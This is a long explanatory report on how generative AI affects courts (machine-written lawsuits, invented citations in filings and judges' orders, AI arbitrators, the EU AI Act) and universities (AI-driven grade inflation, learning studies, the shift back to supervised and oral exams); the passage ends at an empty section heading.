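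Claimants are losing only slightly more often, which suggests that chatbots have not brought in mostly hopeless cases. In Saxony they won at least partly in 21.2% of the ordinary suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Many of those suits began before the rise, so they are a poor test. Urgent cases are a better one because courts decide them within weeks, and their success rate also fell only slightly. The most likely explanation for the rise is that more people have a reason to sue and chatbots make it possible. Few had another source of help. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law, according to a question put to the government in the Bundestag.

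AI's effect on the content of filings is clearer. The court in Hesse describes very long submissions that misstate facts and cite rulings incorrectly. Judges still have to read and check all of it. When they ask a question, the claimant often answers late and incompletely, with another long machine-written letter. The judges' association adds that chatbots often draft an urgent application without telling people that they must first register as unemployed, or advise them to go to court before they have applied to the jobcentre. These people lose weeks in which they could have been receiving money.

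So far the courts have coped. Judges in Hesse finished 8% more cases in 2025 with the same 82 posts. Urgent cases took 1.2 months on average, down from 1.5, while ordinary cases took 20.7 months, up from 20. If the number of urgent cases keeps growing, people with ordinary claims will probably wait longest, because a judge has to deal with a threatened eviction before a disputed pension. More worryingly, the same report describes judges' impression that claimants trust a chatbot's legal assessment more than the court's. This impression comes from only one state, but a court that loses people's trust also loses some of its legitimacy.

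### Fines, bans and shorter answers

Judges have acted most firmly against invented citations. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing them. Others have kept filing such citations, though many people expected the embarrassment to deter them. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database that the Stanford researchers used, had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts. He recalled ten cases from ten courts on a single day. One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs.

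Fines for fake citations deter lawyers, who have a licence and a reputation to lose, more than they deter someone who is suing once, has little money and believes the citation is real. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* counts at least 24 self-represented people whom American courts have fined for their use of AI since mid-2023, including an Illinois plaintiff who had to pay $1,500. Fake citations are also the easiest AI error to catch, because a clerk or a computer can look each one up. A forty-page argument that cites real cases but is irrelevant to the dispute takes much longer to deal with.

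In November 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal imposed a stronger restriction on a disbarred lawyer who had filed more than 70 documents in one case since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges told the clerk to reject anything further from him unless a lawyer in good standing had signed it (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). The order restores an older check on filings, because a lawyer who signs risks her own licence. It works against a single prolific filer, but it would not help a court that receives bad documents from many different people.

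Such orders also depend on judges recognising AI text, which the Stanford work suggests is hard. In September the same Florida court had criticised a family lawyer for what it called "AI slop" and warned that it might refer her for discipline. The panel also found her motion late, frivolous and legally insufficient. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that she denied using AI to write court documents. A rule against frivolous or incomprehensible filings avoids the problem, since the judge need not decide who or what wrote them.

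In October 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who file irrelevant AI-generated arguments, and will not always have time to explain at length why such an argument is baseless. The case involved a man without a lawyer who told her that he had relied on AI. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that she also sees filings growing longer, more aggressive and at times incomprehensible.

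Griffin's approach limits how much the judge writes in response, without restricting the right to file. It is probably the cheapest measure available, and it needs no new law. But a losing party learns from the judge's reasons that somebody considered the case. Someone who files thirty confident pages written by a chatbot and receives a two-sentence ruling may well go on believing the chatbot.

### Forms and fees

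A standard form has fields for the facts the judge needs, in order, and little space for legal prose. Federal courts already offer forms for common kinds of self-represented cases. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, flagged complaints on forms contained fewer citations than unflagged ones, while the pattern was reversed in freely written complaints. This suggests that forms limit padding even when people use a chatbot, though people who choose a form may differ from those who don't. The German judges' association wants guided online applications for social courts, and the Frankfurt social court is trying out video calls in which staff write down the claim.

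Saxony's justice minister has raised the idea of a court fee after complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). The newspaper taz reported on 20 November that the justice ministers of the German states were calling for action against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". The Hesse court argues for fees because it expects them to raise lawyers' pay for social cases, which is low under Germany's present flat rates. More lawyers would then take these cases, tell clients when a claim is hopeless and present the other claims briefly. Legal aid would cover people who could not pay the fee.

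American experience suggests that a modest fee won't stop the growth in filings. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file, but self-represented filings still rose by half. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so most of the additional plaintiffs paid. In a German social court, where many claimants live on basic income support, a fee without reliable legal aid would probably keep out people with good claims, as Britain's employment tribunal fees did.

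### Access to a court or access to justice?

Lawyers and scholars have complained for decades that ordinary people cannot afford to use the courts, and AI has made it easier for them to sue. Nearly four in five flagged plaintiffs in Cohen-Sasson's study had not appeared in the sample before, so chatbots are not just helping habitual litigants sue more often. Some of these new plaintiffs benefit from putting a grievance before a judge even if they lose. If 50% more people file and the chance of winning stays the same, more people win.

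The argument against AI-drafted lawsuits is that nobody has found a gain in win rates, and that the lawsuits burden other people. The defendant has to answer each complaint, often by paying a lawyer, and people with strong claims have to share the judge's time with people who have weak ones. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has so far widened access to drafting more than access to remedies.

The evidence on win rates is limited, however. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won three of them. The true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, compared with 8.4% for unflagged complaints. These figures also leave out settlements, which are how most successful plaintiffs get paid. And the complaints date from 2025 or earlier, when language models were considerably weaker than they are now.

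AI may do the most good for people whom these figures leave out. In state courts, companies sue large numbers of people over unpaid debts, and many of those people lose automatically because they never reply. Replying can help because the company sometimes has the wrong person or cannot prove the amount. A reply is short and the facts are simple, so a chatbot could help many of them send one. Cohen-Sasson's data cover neither state courts nor people who defend themselves, so they would not show this benefit.

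## Which parts of judging can AI do?

Judging involves several tasks, and AI does some of them much better than others. Suppose a tenant sues because her landlord kept her deposit, and he says she ruined the carpet. Someone has to research the statute and earlier cases, and summarize the record, which here includes the lease, photographs and two years of text messages. The judge then finds the facts, such as whether the stain was there when the tenant moved in. If the statute lets a landlord charge for anything beyond "ordinary wear", the judge also has to interpret that phrase, because a lawyer could argue that a stain falls on either side of it. Finally, the judge writes reasons and signs the judgment, taking responsibility for it.

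Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others. Invented citations are easy to catch, but a summary that leaves out the one message that mattered looks good until someone checks the record. If the judge believes the wrong person about the carpet, nobody may ever find out.

### What American judges use AI for

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, e-mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 American bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file, and two said they used it to make decisions.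 Judges thought their staff used AI more than they did, though some said they did not know.

The 390 judges who did not reply could change these results a great deal. If none of them used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The reported margin of error of nine percentage points covers only random sampling error, not this uncertainty. Neither extreme is likely, but it is unclear whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges who find AI interesting may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the figure. Some who use it may have chosen not to reply because press coverage of AI use had embarrassed two colleagues six weeks earlier, which would lower it.

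Each federal judge largely sets the rules for her chambers, the small office of clerks and assistants who work for her. A third of the judges permit or encourage AI there, 20.4% forbid it, 17.6% discourage it without forbidding it, and 24.1% have no official policy. In practice, these policies overlap a lot. Some judges who forbid AI still let clerks use it for legal research, and some who encourage it don't let it write orders. Many of those who explained their rules drew roughly the same line between looking things up and writing or deciding.

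AI also makes mistakes in legal research and summaries. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI's memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. AI tools built into legal databases are less likely to invent cases, but they can still misstate what a real case decided.

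### Errors in the court's own orders

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings after their staff used AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit when the defendants' lawyers pointed out mistakes. In a letter to the judge, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed quotations that the defendants said they had never made, quotations missing from the decisions cited, and cases whose outcomes the opinion had misstated. Reuters (2025) reported that Neals blamed "human error" and that a law school intern was involved. Neals then banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that the ban dismayed people who think courts should learn to use AI.

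The other case took much longer to resolve. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named eleven plaintiffs who were not in the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Wingate later said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which went onto the docket without the usual review.

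He replaced the order after the state's lawyers complained, but the new version still cited a case that does not exist. He also took the original off the public docket, refused to restore it and called the errors "clerical". The appeals court could read the original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

On 22 October 2026 that court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out the longer-lasting injunction that had followed and ordered a different judge to take over the case. It imposed no penalty and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime, as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The mistake therefore did some harm to the teachers and students who had sued. But the court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so they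 might have lost the injunction anyway.

All of these errors were easy to catch. In both cases the other side's lawyers found them within about three weeks by comparing names and quotations with the originals. Nobody knows how many other orders rely on a summary that left something out.

AI text can also end up in a court order when nobody at the court has used AI, because American trial judges often sign orders that one side's lawyer has drafted. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case. The order relied on cases that do not exist, and the husband's lawyer appeared to have written it.

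A Canadian case tested what a decision-maker may delegate to AI. An arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties appoint, had dismissed a C$1.2 million claim against a Quebec health authority as too late. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled his award because every legal authority it cited was invented, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The arbitrator said he had reached and written the decision himself and only then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check.

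If he is right, AI did not make the decision. Justice Martin Sheehan still held that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision-making authority, because the invented sources were the only ones supporting his reasoning. On this view, a decision includes its reasons, and someone who adds them later without reading them has not finished deciding. Sheehan compared AI to a law clerk, who may help as long as the reasoning remains the decision-maker's own, and said minor use of AI would not necessarily undo an award. The guidelines in his ruling also apply to judges, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026).

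### An AI that sticks to the rules

Researchers have also tested AI on the harder task of applying law to facts. The starting point is a 2016 study in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied, from judge to judge, how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings. Legally, only precedent should have mattered, but sympathy swayed the judges and precedent had no detectable effect.

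In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students. Rewording the instructions did not make the model act more like a human judge.

Later experiments had similar results. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner. In one test, judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, a question with complicated but fairly definite rules. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models were completely consistent and made no mistakes.

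Posner does not take this as proof that AI judges better. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, makes a similar point, that the judges' departures from the rules could be a sign of fallibility or of wisdom. Which it is probably depends on the case. A tenant with a stained carpet mostly wants the same result as other tenants with stained carpets. In a case that the legislature never foresaw, a judge's discomfort may be a sign that the rule gives the wrong result. But the war crimes experiment is weak evidence of wisdom, because the judges were swayed by a trait that the law treats as irrelevant.

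The experiments leave out much of what judges do. The judges and the models received the facts in writing, so they didn't have to decide which witnesses to believe. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. An international war crimes appeal is also unfamiliar work for American federal judges, who might follow precedent more closely in an ordinary case.

Judges have also begun to ask AI to help them choose between readings of a text. One American appeals judge wrote in his opinion that he had consulted an AI model about whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds.

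### Where AI drafts the decision

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private arbitration, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes how it works. Both sides have to agree to use it, either in their contract or once the dispute has begun. They submit their documents, the software summarises the case, and each side can comment on the summary. The software then proposes an outcome based on a standard rulebook and the pattern of past decisions. A human arbitrator checks the summary, the comments and the reasoning, makes any changes and issues the award.

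As of March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's decision-drafting software had not produced a single award, partly because both sides must consent to its use. Before launch, the association forecast that it would save 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Those savings are modest for software that drafts the whole decision, presumably because a person still has to read the file. A quicker check would save more time but catch fewer errors.

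Public courts abroad mostly use AI to get through large numbers of similar cases, and a judge still signs the rulings. In Germany, the higher regional court in Stuttgart had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals over cheating on diesel emissions. Its software, OLGA, sorts the files by features such as engine type, so judges can handle similar cases together. IBM, which built it, says it cut the time per case by more than half. In Frankfurt, a program called Frauke suggests standard passages for judgments on delayed flights.

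Brazil has roughly 80 million pending cases. Its Supreme Court uses a program called Victor to spot appeals that raise issues the court has already singled out as important. In 2025, the country's National Council of Justice adopted rules that let judges use generative AI as an aid, provided they review the result and stay responsible for it.

China has gone furthest in building AI into judges' work. Its Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide for them. Earlier that year, the South China Morning Post reported that software recommended laws and drafted documents for judges across the country, and that officials credited it with cutting the average judge's workload by more than a third. A judge who rejected its recommendation had to explain why in writing. This rule gave busy judges a reason to agree, so the software had a good deal of influence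 over decisions that were formally theirs.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares Brazil and China with the United States and examines how governance, data and local conditions affect what AI can do for a court. *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) reports that many courts around the world have adopted automated adjudicators. Such reports need care, because for years people cited Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, until the country's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing one.

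### Why a judgment might need a person

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in an essay published in 1978 that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in how the parties take part: they present evidence and arguments, and the decision has to respond to them. A judge who signs a decision without considering those arguments denies the parties that role, whether a clerk or a machine wrote the decision.

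Posner's first objection to AI judges is that the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer. Human judges have the same problem. In the 2016 experiment, sympathy for the defendant changed the judges' decisions, but their written reasons did not mention it. Reasons are useful even when they are not a sincere account of the judge's thinking, because the losing party can see whether the court understood their argument, and appeal judges can test each step. When the Mississippi case was on appeal, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Appeal judges could test an AI's reasons in the same way, which weakens Posner's objection.

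A better objection is that a language model has no career or reputation to lose, and the company that made it owes the tenant nothing. Judges can be held responsible for their mistakes. Wingate lost the case and had to explain himself in writing to a senator, and one judge in the American survey wrote that publishing an opinion with invented citations would be reason to consider resigning. This accountability is thin in practice, since federal judges hold office for life and neither Wingate nor Neals lost his post, but it still gives a judge a motive to check. Posner adds that courts work within a system of appeals, other jurisdictions and political pressure that would be hard to rebuild around a machine. He wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

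Whether a judge is human seems to matter less to people than one might expect. In 2022, the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of imagined court proceedings. Respondents rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could follow. An AI that held a hearing sometimes scored as well as a human who did not. Respondents mostly doubted that an AI would be accurate and thorough, and those doubts could fade as the systems improve. The cases were imagined, though, and people who lose real ones may react differently.

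### Why a fast decision might be fairer

Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association, used to be chief justice of Michigan. In that job she reviewed complaints that judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. An AI would make mistakes too, but it would never be short of time for its cases.

One judge in the federal survey reported having between 3,500 and 5,500 open cases. Dividing a 2,000-hour working year equally among them would leave 22 to 34 minutes for each. A judge with that many cases probably sits in a bankruptcy court, where most cases are routine, but the example shows how little attention a human judge may be able to give each one. For someone who needs the money now, a fairly good judgment next week may be more useful than a careful one after the 20 months or so that an ordinary case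 takes in Hesse's social courts.

German courts have used computers to issue orders to pay for decades, without any AI. A creditor applies for an order, and the court sends it out without examining whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, and an objection can take the case to a judge. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can get a second order, enforceable like a judgment. An AI that read both sides' documents would be an improvement.

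A court could let AI decide cases and have judges hear appeals, but only if few enough people appeal. Suppose a court receives 1,000 deposit disputes a year and its judges can hear 800, so the backlog grows by 200 a year. If an AI decides every case within a week and 30% of the losers appeal, the judges have 300 cases to hear and time to spare. But quick decisions attract people who would not otherwise have sued. If 3,000 people sue and 30% of the losers appeal, the judges have 900 cases and the backlog grows again. Chatbots have already made it easier to file a lawsuit, and they would make it easier to appeal too.

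The right to appeal also helps mostly people who use it, so a wrong decision against one of the many debtors who never reply would stand. Letting the loser ask for a judge by ticking a box, with no fee and no legal argument, would reach more of them, but courts would have more appeals to hear.

A consistent AI that misread the deposit law would misread it in every case, just as Australia's debt software applied one wrong assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. But a single repeated error is easier to find and correct than a thousand different ones, if somebody is checking.

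The two arguments mostly concern different tasks, so a court could accept both.

| Task | Can others spot a mistake? | Case for a human judge | Case for a fast AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Easily, by looking up the sources | Weak, if somebody checks | Strong |
| Summarising the record | Only by rereading it, though the parties can comment | Moderate | Strong |
| Finding facts | Often not | Strong when witnesses disagree | Strong when documents settle the matter |
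| Choosing between readings of the law | Yes, on appeal | Strong when the question is new or close | Strong when the rule is settled |
| Writing reasons | Partly | Moderate, since the judge must make them her own | Strong in routine cases |
| Taking responsibility | Not applicable | Decisive | None |

### What the EU allows

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also sorts AI in courts by task. It treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A program that proposes who should win is therefore high-risk. The rule also covers similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution, which would probably include an AI arbitrator. Makers of high-risk systems must test and document them and design them so that a person can oversee them. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such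 as software that removes names from judgments, and many tools that do only a narrow or preparatory job, probably including a program that checks whether cited cases exist.

The Act does not expressly ban AI judges. Its preamble says that AI may support a judge's decision but that the final decision must remain a human activity. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it is not binding by itself. National law sets firmer barriers, such as the German constitution, which entrusts judicial power to judges.

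The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027. Once they apply, a party who loses a case in which the court relied on such a system will often be able to ask what part the system played in the decision.

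## Can a degree still show what a student knows?

Employers can ignore a degree they doubt, whereas the losing side in a court case has to obey the judgment. Universities award degrees mostly on the basis of grades. In many subjects, a large part of each grade comes from essays, reports and programs that students produce at home, where no teacher sees how they did the work.

In HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates said they used generative AI to support assessed work. That includes asking a chatbot to explain a difficult chapter, which many teachers would welcome. Far fewer students admit to cheating. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, describes a Cornell study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, in which 9% said they had used AI to cheat. That figure is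 almost certainly too low for today, because people under-report cheating and, as Kumar (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*, the data date from spring 2024, when AI essays were often shallow and full of errors.

### Half a million grades in Texas

Grades are better evidence than what students admit to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied 507,076 enrolments at a large, selective public university in Texas, following the same 319 courses every autumn from 2018 to 2025. State law requires public universities there to post their syllabi online, and this one also publishes how many students get each grade.

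He began by measuring how exposed each course was to AI. He took each course's syllabus for autumn 2022, which the university had published three months before ChatGPT came out, and had a language model list everything students had to do, such as "write essay" or "present findings". A course's exposure is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding, so a course with two such tasks out of eight scores 0.25. The syllabi predate ChatGPT, so professors who later changed their assignments in response to it could not affect the score.

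Chirikov then used difference-in-differences to compare how grades changed in more and less exposed courses. Grades in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2022. Afterwards, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in the more exposed courses, a difference equal to about 30% of the 2022 level.

Exposure runs from 0 to 1, so the 13 points are the estimated gap between a course with no writing or coding and one made up entirely of them. The average course scored 0.24, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The unadjusted share of A grades rose by about as much, from 44% to 48%.

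There is good evidence that AI was doing some of the homework. Chirikov split courses by how much homework counted towards the final grade. Where it counted for less than the median of 30%, full exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by an estimated 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. If grades had risen because students learned more, or because abler students moved into writing courses, they should also have risen in courses that rely on supervised exams.

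Chirikov also checked oral presentations, which he expected AI to help with much less, and found no significant effect on grades. This check is weak because the estimate was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 18 either way, so an effect as large as the one for writing would fit the data too. Students can also ask a chatbot to write their talk. The study covers one university, and he could not observe who used AI. Coding made up only about 1% of tasks, so the result is essentially about writing.

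Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 5,700 courses and 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They compared courses where at least 40% of the grade came from presentations, homework or take-home exams with courses where at most 10% did. After ChatGPT was released, grades in the first group rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the second. This average rise is small, but the gains went mostly to weak students, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%. The result is less secure than Chirikov's, because when they matched each course with a similar one, the rise in the second year was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their survey found that every student was using AI for coursework by the autumn of 2024, while teachers had barely changed their courses.

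### What an A is worth

Suppose 100 students take a course and 40 of them master it. An A goes to 36 of those 40 (90%) and to about 7 of the other 60 (12%). An employer who sees an A can be 83% sure the student has mastered the course, since 36 of the about 43 students with an A have. Now suppose some students who have not mastered the course use AI to get an A.

| Extra A grades without mastery, per 100 students | A grades in total | Chance that an A means mastery |
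|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 83% |
| 3, as in the average Texas course | 46 | 78% |
| 13, as in a course of nothing but writing and coding | 56 | 64% |

An A from the average course is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that a student knows the subject, but it is still quite informative, given that only 40% of the class mastered the material. It may have weakened less than this, because most of the new A grades in Texas seem to have gone to students who would otherwise have had an A-minus or a B-plus, and some of them presumably knew the subject well. But the data end in 2025, and AI has become much better at writing since then.

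AI can also make grades less informative without raising them. Suppose 10 of the 36 good students let AI write their essays, still get an A and never master the course. The number of A grades stays at 43, so grade statistics would not show the change, but only 60% of the students with an A have now mastered the course. Looking at a whole transcript doesn't help an employer much. Random errors in 30 grades tend to cancel out, but a student who has a chatbot write one essay probably does the same with others.

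According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, the 86 students of Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. Classes usually average between 65% and 80% on it, and many of the students had used the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT gave him. After he made the final a supervised exam, 18 students dropped the course and the average fell to 48.6%. One class proves little about others, and the final may have been harder than the midterm, but a harder exam alone could hardly explain so large a fall.

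### Does AI teach students or do their work?

Whether the 10 good students in the example stop learning depends on how they use AI. An early experiment, published in 2025 but run with the much older GPT-4, tested chatbots for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but then did 17% worse in an exam where they couldn't use it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did not do worse in the exam.

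*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 school pupils in China for 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, and within six months their scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. The losses were mostly among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and got high marks. Those who spent as long on homework as before lost little. The pupils chose when to start using AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

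Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and the recent ones have more encouraging results. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes in spring 2025 to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use AI, mostly GPT-4o, which is also an old model by now. In a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56%. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, although chance could just about explain that smaller gap. The advantage lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay, but only about seven students had done that.

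In a much larger trial that lasted whole terms, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*) invited teachers of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in total. Some built a coach that asked questions before giving any answer, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes got their tool immediately and which waited a term. On supervised exams, the students with the tools gained 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past ten to twelve classmates. Presumably many students in the waiting classes were already using ordinary chatbots, so the gain came from the tools' design. However, the range of uncertainty is wide, and its lower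 end is close to no effect. Teachers willing to build their own tools are also likely to be keener than most.

AI can also match a human tutor, at least in a one-hour session. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, between two practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Students with AI tutors gained about 6 points more than those who watched the videos, and almost exactly as much as those with human experts. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, compared with about $75 for a human. The researchers work for the company Handshake AI, but they have published their data.

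These results conflict less than they seem to. All the gains came where students knew they would soon have to show what they could do without AI, or where the tool did not give them the answers. The losses in China came from homework, which pupils could hand in without learning anything. If a university bases its grades on unsupervised work, its students have a reason to use AI in the way that teaches them least.

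### Back to the exam hall

Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal winner who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, now gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not the answers are right, because marking for correctness rewards students who use AI and penalises honest ones. He told reporters this was "not a very good system", but he knows of no better one, according to Greenwood. Homework becomes practice again, and grades have to depend mostly on exams.

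Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the British think tank Policy Exchange urged universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately". The think tank had sent freedom-of-information requests to 120 universities in 2024. Of these, 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that count, only 10% of institutions monitored all such exams online, and 70% planned to continue with unsupervised ones. In November the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, said it expected assessment to be "secure", which in many cases will mean tests without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026). EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) adds that universities that fall short could face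 sanctions.

American universities are also changing their exams, without a regulator telling them to. Sales of blue books, the booklets for handwritten exams, rose by about 80% over two academic years at Berkeley's student store, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. But handwriting prevents students from using chatbots only if somebody is watching. One of Kumar's students sat at the back of a large lecture hall during an in-class test and saw many others consulting ChatGPT on their phones.

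Oral exams are harder to fake than written work. *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026) describes a Cornell course in which Chris Schaffer's 70 biomedical engineering students hand in written problem sets and then defend them in 20-minute sessions. He shares the sessions with his teaching assistants, who no longer mark the written work. One student said she came to value the time with an instructor, and that having to admit out loud when she didn't know something made her study.

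The drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, nearly two working weeks for one examiner. Adding a second examiner to guard against bias doubles that. Marking 200 essays at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, so replacing an essay with an oral exam adds only 17 hours, while keeping both adds the full 67. A supervised written exam adds much less work, since four people can watch 200 students for three hours, a total of 12 hours. That is probably why most universities will choose the exam hall.

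Universities can run oral exams with less staff time, but the methods all have drawbacks. Another Cornell engineering professor interviews each of his 180 students for four minutes. This takes only 12 hours in total, but each student has time for perhaps two questions. At New York University, Panos Ipeirotis had a chatbot with a cloned voice examine his business students on their group projects, and he marked the results with AI's help. Universities could give an exam like that to thousands of students at almost no cost. However, his students took it at home, where they could get answers from a second chatbot unless somebody was watching.

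Oral exams can also measure how well students speak instead of what they know. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, warns that examiners who mark students on fluency will penalise those who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, object that universities may reward students who already speak well without teaching the others how to. Extra time and a published list of what examiners look for would help with both problems, though they would add some hours of work.

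A broader objection is that no exam can test everything a degree should cover. A student needs weeks to write a research paper or build an app, so a university that examined only what fits into three hours would soon teach only that. Chirikov makes this argument in *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (Times Higher Education, 2026), although his own figures are a main piece of evidence for the other side. One provost called a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" in a Times Higher Education article of that name, published after the regulator's announcement. Rust thinks universities can satisfy the regulator without scrapping coursework (*Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, 2026).

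The University of Sydney has a workable compromise. It divides assessment into "secure" tasks, which staff supervise in person, and "open" tasks, in which students may use AI. If the secure tasks cover what every graduate must know, a few each year may be enough to make the degree credible, and the open tasks can go back to being practice. A student who lets AI do all the open tasks will then probably fail a secure one. The weak point is that universities must be willing to fail students. Nineteen students in one class failed Serrano's final. Because universities depend partly on fees, a department where a fifth of students failed every secure test would be under pressure to make the tests easier.

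### What else are students paying for?

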